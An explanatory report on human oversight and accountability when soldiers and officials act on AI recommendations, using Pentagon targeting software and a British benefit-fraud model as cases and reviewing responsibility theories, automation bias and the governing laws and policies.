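# Human oversight and accountability for AI recommendations in military and government decisions

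## How AI recommendations enter military and government decisions

Armed forces and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to suggest which building to strike, which benefit claim to check or which clause to put in a contract. In most of these uses, a person keeps the legal power to decide, and the software supplies a recommendation, meaning any output that a person receives as a basis for a decision. Human oversight is that person's review of the output. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify the decision to a body that can question it and impose consequences, such as a court, a legislature or a superior officer. Governments rely on oversight to secure accountability, because an official who approved a strike or the refusal of a benefit can answer for it. It is harder to establish whether the official exercised any judgment than whether they gave approval.

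### A nominated target and a flagged benefit claim

A nominated target starts as sensor data. The Maven Smart System, the US military's Palantir-built intelligence and targeting platform, takes in satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals from more than 150 sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target and a blue outline around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another component suggests a weapon and munition for each target. An analyst or commander accepts, changes or rejects the nomination, and after approval a crew carries out the attack. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters story that Newsmax ran as *Pentagon to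 Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

The flagged benefit claim comes from Britain, where new claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, can ask for an advance on their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks these requests for signs of fraud. In the public record for its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP describes a supervised machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts new cases using patterns in past cases that people have labelled. The Guardian explained the process in *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023). Past claims go into the model, which then scores each new claim. If the score is high, the department withholds the money while a human reviewer checks the claim. The reviewer either releases the payment or refers the claim for investigation, and the result goes back into the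 model.

Payment stops before any official has looked at the file, so the recommendation harms the claimant even if the reviewer later rejects it. If reviewers confirm flags without checking them, the department's last step feeds the model's own flags back into it as findings.

The department's top official told Parliament that, over three years, DWP agents rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high-risk, for a direct saving of under £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* The model scores roughly one million people a year, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, so 7,000 is a small number by comparison. It also leaves out flagged requests that agents reviewed and then paid, so it doesn't show how often they disagreed with the score.

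### Decision support, autonomous weapons and automated decisions

Maven and the advances model are both decision-support systems, meaning software that produces a recommendation, ranking or draft which a person may accept, change or reject. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists the functions such a system can have. It can describe, by filtering and flagging information, predict, such as where enemy troops will move, and recommend, by nominating a target or ranking courses of action. One system may do any or all of these.

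Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun place it in a single phase of the targeting cycle, the execution of the mission. Decision support is also used earlier, to draw up target lists, and afterwards, to assess damage. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The safety of decision support therefore depends on whether its users can challenge, correct or ignore its output.

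In civil administration, the counterpart of an autonomous weapon is a fully automated decision, which software makes without an official's approval. For example, a computer may refuse a claim and send the refusal letter.

These categories describe how people use a system more than what the system is. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot missile battery. The same hardware has a manual mode, where the operator decides whether to engage the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages it independently. The advances model also fits more than one category, because it supports an official's decision to pay or refuse, but according to the Guardian, the score alone triggers the pause in payment.

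### Who holds the decision

Decision authority is the power to settle a matter. It is formal when law or rank assigns it, and effective when someone's choice in fact determines the outcome. Official texts mostly concern formal authority. The strategy of the US Department of Defense, which also uses the name Department of War, keeps decision-making responsibility with military leaders and authorised personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the United Nations that the humans using a system, not the system, must comply with the law of war and remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful. Both positions assign a duty without showing that the person who holds it made the choice.

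AI recommendations can shift effective authority over a decision without anyone reassigning it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a system that ranks targets influences which ones its users see and concentrate on. A commander cannot weigh a target that the system doesn't show. Authority can also shift to other people. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes how staff at the UK Department for Work and Pensions review advance claims whose score passes a threshold. The person who sets that threshold, who may never open a claimant's file, decides which claimants get a second look.

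Writers on oversight sort the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting:

- A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, like the agent who rejects or pays a flagged advance.
- A person on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, like a crew watching a missile battery in its automatic mode.
- A person over the loop sets the rules and reviews overall results, like the official who chooses the fraud threshold.

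A human in the loop may review AI recommendations carefully or rubber-stamp them, which means approving them without a review that could have changed the result. A low rate of overrides, or decisions to depart from a recommendation, does not prove rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system would also approve nearly everything. To tell the difference, an investigator needs to know how long reviewers took, what they could see besides the recommendation, and what they did when the system was wrong.

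Two more terms come from psychology. Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants, either by following a wrong one or by missing something the system failed to flag. Blanchard and Bruun warn that it can turn the human into a "passive approver" and that the danger may come from how designers built the system rather than from a lapse by its user. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting automated recommendations that are correct, or more reliable than one's own judgment. Because people can err in either direction, it is difficult to improve oversight by urging them to change. If an agency tells its staff to distrust the software, they may override it more often and make worse decisions.

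### Three routes of adoption

AI reaches commanders through the staff officers who collect information and prepare plans and orders. The Congressional Research Service lists planning support, intelligence analysis, maintenance forecasts and matching personnel to jobs among current military uses. The US Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain who leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) said that one tool had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and that another had cut the time needed to write a spot report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Commanders base decisions on situation reports,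 though the reports are not themselves targeting decisions, and an error in one moves up the chain of command without a separate approval step. The Pentagon also plans to put AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, inside command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *CDAO’s Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide*.

AI recommendations enter government decisions through purchasing when agencies buy AI and when they use it to buy other things. Contractors had a part in 72% of the deployed US civilian AI uses for which agencies disclosed the origin, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Their involvement matters for authority because, as Blanchard and Bruun note, developers may fix general target types while designing a system, long before any operator sees a particular target. ExecutiveGov's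 *Cameron Stanley* reports that the Pentagon is piloting software to draft routine contract language, on the reasoning that about 90% of the terms in its agreements are standard. OpenAI lists drafting and reviewing procurement papers among the tasks for its chatbot on the Pentagon's network, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*.

The remaining route, administrative casework and drafting, affects the most citizens. Brookings found that about half of the Social Security Administration's 2025 AI uses support services and benefits processing, and that 54% of the Justice Department's AI uses support law enforcement. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports that the Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to assess new inmates' potential for misconduct and assign them security levels, and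 also describes AI-drafted reports to Congress. A draft is also a recommendation, but it is awkward to oversee because the official overrides it by editing, usually without leaving a record, and may not notice what it omits.

### How far use has spread

GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025, gives Pentagon personnel access to commercial chatbots. Rogelberg reported 80,000 users of commercial AI tools that month and 1.5 million in June 2026. By late September, 1.7 million of about 3 million personnel had used the portal, roughly half a million of them nearly every day, according to an official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026).

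The number of users has grown, but the earlier and later counts are both uncertain. Officials have given different dates for the figure of 80,000 people who used generative AI before GenAI.mil existed. Harper's source placed it at the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025, while Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, dated it to a year before May 2026. A day after the figure of 1.7 million, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke of 2 million people a week. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported this as "up to 2 million", and the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, as "more than 2 million". The officials were presumably counting different things, since a portal cannot have more users in a week than it has ever had. None of these numbers shows whether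 a person tidied an email or drafted an assessment for a general. Maven, whose outputs are closer to the use of force, grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

Civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that the total at 11 of these agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. The government-wide inventory for 2025 has 3,611 entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the year's growth at 105%; Brookings, starting from a higher total for 2024, put it at 69%. Some of the rise comes from changes in what agencies report. NASA went from 18 entries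 to 425 mainly because it began to list research projects, according to its spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. By Brookings' count, nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still pilots or had not reached deployment. The inventory excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so it does not cover military targeting.

Agencies marked 445 uses in the inventory as "high-impact", a label that applies when AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision and that requires testing and monitoring. Brookings compared entries across two years and found 32 that had lost their earlier high-risk status, including nine Justice Department tools for law enforcement. In more than half of those cases, the agency justified the change by saying that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist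 who worked on the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that this is hard to judge when software informs a person, and that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the process. Under the current rule, an agency can cite human review as a reason to drop safeguards on the software that the reviewer relies on.

Figures from outside the United States are less complete. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) made 1.4 million Universal Credit advances to new claimants in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, according to the fairness assessment for its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Another DWP model screens two million messages a month from claimants for signs that someone may come to harm, so that caseworkers can answer those first, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). NATO acquired a version of Maven in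 March 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports of AI decision support in Gaza and in the Russia–Ukraine war.

### The kinds of evidence

Readers need to combine several kinds of evidence to tell whether reviewers exercise judgment, because adoption figures alone cannot show this. Experiments can isolate the effect of a recommendation, but they cannot reproduce the pressures of a war or a backlog of claims. Accounts from inside a unit can describe those pressures, though they rarely show what the same people would have decided without the software.

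| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Theories of responsibility | What must a person know and control before blame for an approved recommendation is fair? |
| Laws and official policies | Who formally holds the decision, and what must that person do before approving? |
| Experiments and field trials | Does a recommendation change people's choices, and do they catch its errors? |
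| Reports from systems in use | How much time and information do reviewers have, and what happens when a recommendation is wrong? |
| Audits | Did agencies and their oversight bodies do what the rules required? |
| Contracts and court records | Who can inspect, restrict or switch off a system, and what have the parties had to disclose? |
| Official statements | What do institutions claim about speed, savings and human control, and what do they leave out? |

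## Theories of responsibility when a person approves a machine's recommendation

Philosophers usually ask whether a person controlled what happened and knew enough about it before blaming them for a harm. Matthias combines these conditions in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that a person is responsible only if they know the facts surrounding their action, can freely form a decision, and can choose among suitable alternatives. An officer who approves a target recommended by a machine has made a formal choice, but may have known only what was on the screen. Philosophers disagree about who should be held responsible if the target turns out to be wrong, and some think that in certain cases nobody can be.

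### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from the ordinary way of assigning blame for machines, in which the manufacturer specifies how a device will behave and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as specified. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement because their behaviour depends partly on what they have learned in use, which neither party can predict. In one example, a Mars vehicle learns to judge terrain from its own video images and then drives into a hole, although the operator gave no such command and the programmer's algorithm was sound. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control to be blamed fairly.

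Matthias rejects the idea of having a person check every output, in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. The program was meant for places without a senior pathologist, and he argues that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. This objection is weaker for armies and welfare offices, which employ experts but buy software because they have too few for the volume of work. For these users, the size of the responsibility gap depends on how much attention an expert can give each case.

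Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and considers who could stand trial:

- The programmers may have disclosed the risk, and they cannot predict the choices of a truly autonomous machine.
- The commander could answer for the deaths as an artillery officer answers for stray shells, but this becomes less fair the more the machine picks its own targets.
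- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow accepts that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, although he expects the speed of combat to remove the human from the decision. But he also describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets radar data and displays each object as an icon marked friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon is wrong.

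Sparrow leaves that question open, but his theory suggests part of an answer. He says that when a thing with little or no autonomy contributes to a harm, any responsibility lies with the person who put it in a position to do so. Today's targeting and fraud-scoring tools are closer to that description than to the aircraft he imagined. Any responsibility gap in decision support comes mainly from what the people involved did not know or could not check.

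### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Governments had trouble assigning blame long before they had AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson named this the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and acted voluntarily, and then to test the excuses they offer.

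When a benefit claim is wrongly flagged, everyone involved has an excuse. The caseworker who confirmed the flag didn't know how the model had produced the score, the manager who set the threshold never saw the claim, and the developers may say that they only supplied a tool. Under Thompson's approach, an investigator would assess each excuse separately. The caseworker's excuse is good if the department withheld the information, but poor if the caseworker could easily have looked it up. The manager's is weak because a person who sets a threshold for thousands of claims can expect some to be wrongly flagged.

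In practice, the blame may fall on the nearest human operator, even if they had little control over the failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisations behind it. A record of approvals makes it easier to blame the reviewer because it attaches their name to the error, while the choice of threshold may be recorded in the minutes of a meeting held a year earlier.

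Blaming the reviewer can also leave other problems unsolved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the culpability gap that Matthias described from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (people's duty to prevent harm). A department that disciplines the caseworker has found someone culpable, but it may still be unable to tell the claimant why the model flagged them.

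### Tracking and tracing

Designers can address the problem if it lies in what people know and control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions that a system must meet to be under "meaningful human control", a phrase from the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may influence only a minor part of the process or press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

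Their tracking condition requires the whole system, including its operators and software, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which knowing something depends partly on what a person would have believed had the facts been different. A system that reports no children at a target tracks their absence only if it would have reported children had they been there.

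A good record of correct answers does not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies well but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A reviewer who sees only the label cannot detect this kind of error, and neither can an agency that tests the tool on more pictures of the same kind.

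The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The responsibility can come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver, for example, is responsible for a crash because they were able to choose well when they started drinking, even though they no longer were when they crashed. Similarly, pilots should check before they fly that their equipment will let them do their duty, and its designers should make that check possible.

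One person must meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. No one intends misuse, but no one meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap. The same thing could happen with a simple risk score, because the case does not require a machine with a will of its own.

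The two conditions don't specify how responsive a system must be or whose reasons it should track, and a system can satisfy both while its owner does something terrible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and give the example of a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. The commander is guilty because they have meaningful control.

### The reply that commanders and institutions remain responsible

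Some writers deny that there is a responsibility gap, because a person chose the tool and decided where to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report legal scholar Mark Roorda's argument that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep sufficient control even if no human takes part in the attack itself. If they use a weapon in circumstances it does not suit, they are to blame for that decision. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow similarly, arguing that the military chain of command can determine who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, go further and propose that a person could accept a prestigious office on the condition that they take the blame for whatever the machine does, even if nothing else connects them to its actions.

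This reply works better for decision support than for the autonomous weapons that prompted it. A commander or agency head selects the software, sets its thresholds and decides how many people will review its output, usually with far more time than the reviewer gets for each decision. If a manager gives one caseworker 500 flags a day, the manager has largely determined how good the review will be. The manager's responsibility does not cancel the caseworker's, since several people can be responsible for the same harm.

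Sparrow objects that the commander would be held responsible for things they could not control. Champagne and Tonkens's proposal partly answers this, because an officer who agreed to the terms has less reason to complain of unfairness. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't help anyone prevent the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a related point against Roorda, using a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, how well it resists tampering, and how well its operators are trained. They doubt that commanders can assess all of this merely because a procedure requires it.

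The reply therefore succeeds when commanders can find out how a tool performs. If a vendor withholds the test results, the vendor and the official who bought the tool without seeing them each bear some of the responsibility.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs causal power, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and intentions that fit the role. They hold that the first three are also the conditions for moral responsibility. On this account, a willing reviewer in Elish's crumple zone who lacks the knowledge or power to catch errors is not to blame for missing them.

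In practice, writers on oversight usually ask for five things, all of which appear in some form in Sterz and colleagues' account.

The reviewer needs to understand what the system does, how it can fail and what will happen if they intervene. They need to know enough to reduce the risk, but their knowledge does not have to be perfect.

A person may need only a few seconds to stop a factory robot that is about to hit someone, but needs more time to read a benefit claimant's file.

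A judge who sees a "high risk" score before reading the file is likely to notice the facts that support it. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the output only after they have formed a view. Making people think about the case first also seems to help, although they like the system less.

**Power to refuse.** Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an objection that nobody will consider.

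A person who reviews a machine's recommendation may lack the motive to correct it. A manager who must fill posts with the best candidates may not want to correct an unfair ranking if this means interviewing people who look weaker on paper. Accountability can also work against good review. Staff who must report each override, and expect to struggle to justify it, may accept an output they believe is wrong.

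The power to refuse also affects how reviewers see their own part in an outcome. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These are self-reports, and people can be wrong about their own responsibility. Still, an agency that relies on its reviewers' sense of duty has reason to worry if a merely formal choice weakens that sense.

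In design workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers graded by an AI system, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with more selective approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases. An exam-marking exercise with four small groups is weak evidence of how soldiers or caseworkers would behave, but they too have little time for each recommendation if they must review many in a short period.

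### How much a review can catch

If a hypothetical unit has 20 reviewers working for 24 hours and receives 1,000 recommendations in that time, the reviewers have 480 hours in total, or an average of 28.8 minutes for each recommendation. This is an upper limit, since it assumes that 20 people are always at work and do nothing but review.

Let N be the number of recommendations, e the share that are wrong, and d the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. The number of wrong approvals is

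N × e × (1 − d)

If 5% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, there are 50 errors. Reviewers who catch 40% of them catch 20 and miss 30.

Now suppose that a better tool is wrong only 1% of the time, and that reviewers, who rarely see a mistake, catch only 10% of its errors. In 1,000 recommendations, they catch one error and approve nine. The fall in d, the share of errors caught, is an assumption, but a plausible one. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because people then have good reason to attend to other things.

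| Illustrative case | Minutes per item | Errors caught | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 5% wrong, 40% of errors caught | 28.8 | 20 | 30 |
| 1,000 items, 1% wrong, 10% of errors caught | 28.8 | 1 | 9 |
| 5,000 items, 1% wrong, 10% of errors caught | 5.8 | 5 | 45 |

A better tool can thus reduce harm even as human review prevents fewer errors. Wrong approvals fall from 30 to nine, but the same 480 hours of review now prevent one error instead of 20. An agency could truthfully report that results had improved under human review, although the review contributed little to the improvement.

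In the last row of the table, the agency uses the better tool to process five times as many items with the same staff, and wrong approvals rise to 45, more than with the worse tool. A lower error rate does not guarantee less harm if the tool also makes it easier to act more often.

Reviewers also reject good recommendations. Suppose they wrongly reject 2% of the correct ones. With the worse tool, they lose 19 good recommendations and catch 20 bad ones. With the better tool, they lose about 20 and catch one, so even if their time cost nothing, the check would be worthwhile only if a wrong approval did about 20 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Many people would say that wrongly approving a strike on a family's home does that much more harm. It is harder to say this of a fraud flag that delays a payment for a few days. The delay can be serious for someone with no savings, but wrongly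 rejecting a correct flag lets a fraudulent claim through.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

The best-known argument that agencies rely too much on human review is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. Green argues that people cannot do the job these policies give them, because they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. The policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms by offering a protection that doesn't work. Vendors and agencies can then avoid accountability by pointing to the person who made the final decision, much as US agencies can already do to avoid the safeguards on "high-impact" AI.

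The claim that people often fail at oversight in the conditions agencies give them is easier to defend than the claim that they always fail. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green himself points to overseers with tight schedules and many cases to review. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They cite cases where operators caught a system's errors, and research in which people who had met faulty outputs in training became better at spotting them. They also describe a method in which the software proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. The software decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, this made joint decisions more accurate. How often people follow wrong advice has to be measured in experiments with soldiers and officials.

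Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test. Showing that oversight policies cause governments to adopt bad tools requires knowing what agencies would have done without the policies, which can't be determined from the wording of 41 policies. Some agencies might have rejected the tool. Others might have bought it and dropped the reviewers, which in the first illustrative case would have meant 20 more wrong decisions. Green's argument is a good reason not to accept a 5% error rate just because people review the recommendations, but it does little to justify removing the reviewers.

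Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public must then be able to review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency can adopt the tool only if that process approves them. In terms of the calculation, the agency would have to measure d before relying on it.

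This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the tool, whom the reply about commanders and institutions also holds responsible. But members of an oversight body, like caseworkers, need time, information, the power to refuse and a motive to use it, and an agency that wants the software will be tempted to approve its own evidence. Public review is also difficult for a secret targeting system, where a legislative committee or an inspector with security clearance may be the nearest substitute. Approval in advance cannot catch unforeseen cases, such as a claimant flagged for a large bank transfer that was money for a funeral, so someone still has to read the file.

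## What laws and official policies require of the human reviewer

Most laws and policies on AI recommendations require an agency to put a person in charge of the decision, but few require it to show that this person catches errors. Green wants agencies to have that evidence before they adopt a tool. The consequences of a breach vary widely. If a computer rejects a European's loan application, the applicant can go to court under data protection law, whereas the Pentagon can waive parts of its own directive on autonomous weapons.

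### Verifying a target under the law of war

Parties to an armed conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). These duties are older than AI and apply to every attack, whether a person or an AI system suggested the target.

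Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the reviewer's duties most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic duties as customary law. Article 57 binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it covers both the staff officer who compiles a target list and the commander who approves it. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and governments generally read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time. A unit under fire may have only a few seconds and no information beyond the recommendation, but a commander with a day to decide and a drone overhead would struggle to defend approving a recommended building without looking at it.

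Software can help with verification, but it can't settle everything the treaty leaves to judgment. A program may estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, but someone still has to decide whether that number is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. The treaty sets no figure for how much doubt is enough, so a reviewer who sees an "80% match" must decide whether the remaining doubt requires treating the person as a civilian.

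If an attack breaks these rules, the state is responsible and may owe compensation. Convicting an individual is harder because the protocol's most serious offences require a wilful attack, and ordinary carelessness in trusting an AI recommendation would not normally be enough. A court may therefore never have to decide how much checking such a recommendation needs.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

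The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds every organisation in the department. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association pointed out that neither the 2023 version nor the 2012 original defines "appropriate".

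That sentence regulates design, so a weapon complies if it allows its operator to exercise judgment, even if a tired operator fails to do so. Other provisions come closer to regulating what people do. Operators must use the weapon with "appropriate care" and within the law of war, the services must certify that operators have been trained, and the controls must be easy for a trained person to understand.

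An Army colonel misread the directive in 2021 when he said Pentagon policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 revision did not add that requirement. The directive instead requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt. As of 2019, no weapon had needed the senior review, Breaking Defense reported. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need", but Congress now requires notice of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

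The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven recommends targets but does not fire weapons. The department's dictionary defines a weapon system to include equipment related to the weapon, so a lawyer could argue that the directive covers targeting software built into a missile battery. That argument is harder to make for a platform that serves many units and weapons.

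Even where the directive does apply, a weapon whose software recommends targets usually counts as semi-autonomous, which Just Security roughly equates with having a human in the loop. The software may alert the operator to potential targets and rank those already selected, as long as the operator controls which targets to engage. The operator must choose individual targets or a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks; approving every tank of a certain model doesn't count as selection. But the definition sets no minimum time or standard for the operator's review, so an operator who approves each nomination after two seconds has still selected the target, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous.

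Weapons classified as semi-autonomous skip the senior review, though they still go through testing. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs the review, senior officials must verify that its interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. The directive sets no penalty for a breach. The Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets apply to more than weapons, but a congressional auditor described them to KJZZ as a memo rather than a department instruction.

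### Changes to US military policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews afterwards. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to a rapid update. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

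Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable". That phrase refers to obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The memorandum does not specify how a commander should check a recommended target, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

The memorandum may eventually change which rules apply to decision-support software. It rescinds a 2024 predecessor whose accompanying framework had set minimum safeguards for high-impact national security uses of AI. In its place, the White House ordered a new governance policy for national security systems, to be as consistent as is "appropriate" with the rules for civilian agencies. That wording lets officials follow the civilian rules closely or loosely. If they follow them closely, targeting software could face requirements for testing and human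 oversight that Directive 3000.09 does not impose on it.

Targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to attack, covers decision support more directly. In April the Pentagon approved a revision without publishing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop instead of in it. The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and says clear ethical guidelines are needed, but doesn't supply them.

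In reply, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements can be true if the official was describing current practice and the chapter described a possible future. The official did not say which decisions count as critical.

Congress may write some of this into law. In June a Senate committee approved provisions for the 2027 defence bill on human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The wording of such laws has mattered more in practice since January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

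### British policy and agreements between states

British policy covers AI across defence, including software that is not part of a weapon. Its rulebook, JSP 936, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares this phrase with the American and NATO wording. "Oversight" is arguably weaker than "judgment", since a person can oversee a system by checking its overall results once a week. Neither term specifies how much a reviewer must check before approving a particular target.

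The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of governments have endorsed, contains the clearest warning about automation bias, but it is not legally binding. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration treats automation bias mainly as a training problem, although the number of recommendations per reviewer may matter as much.

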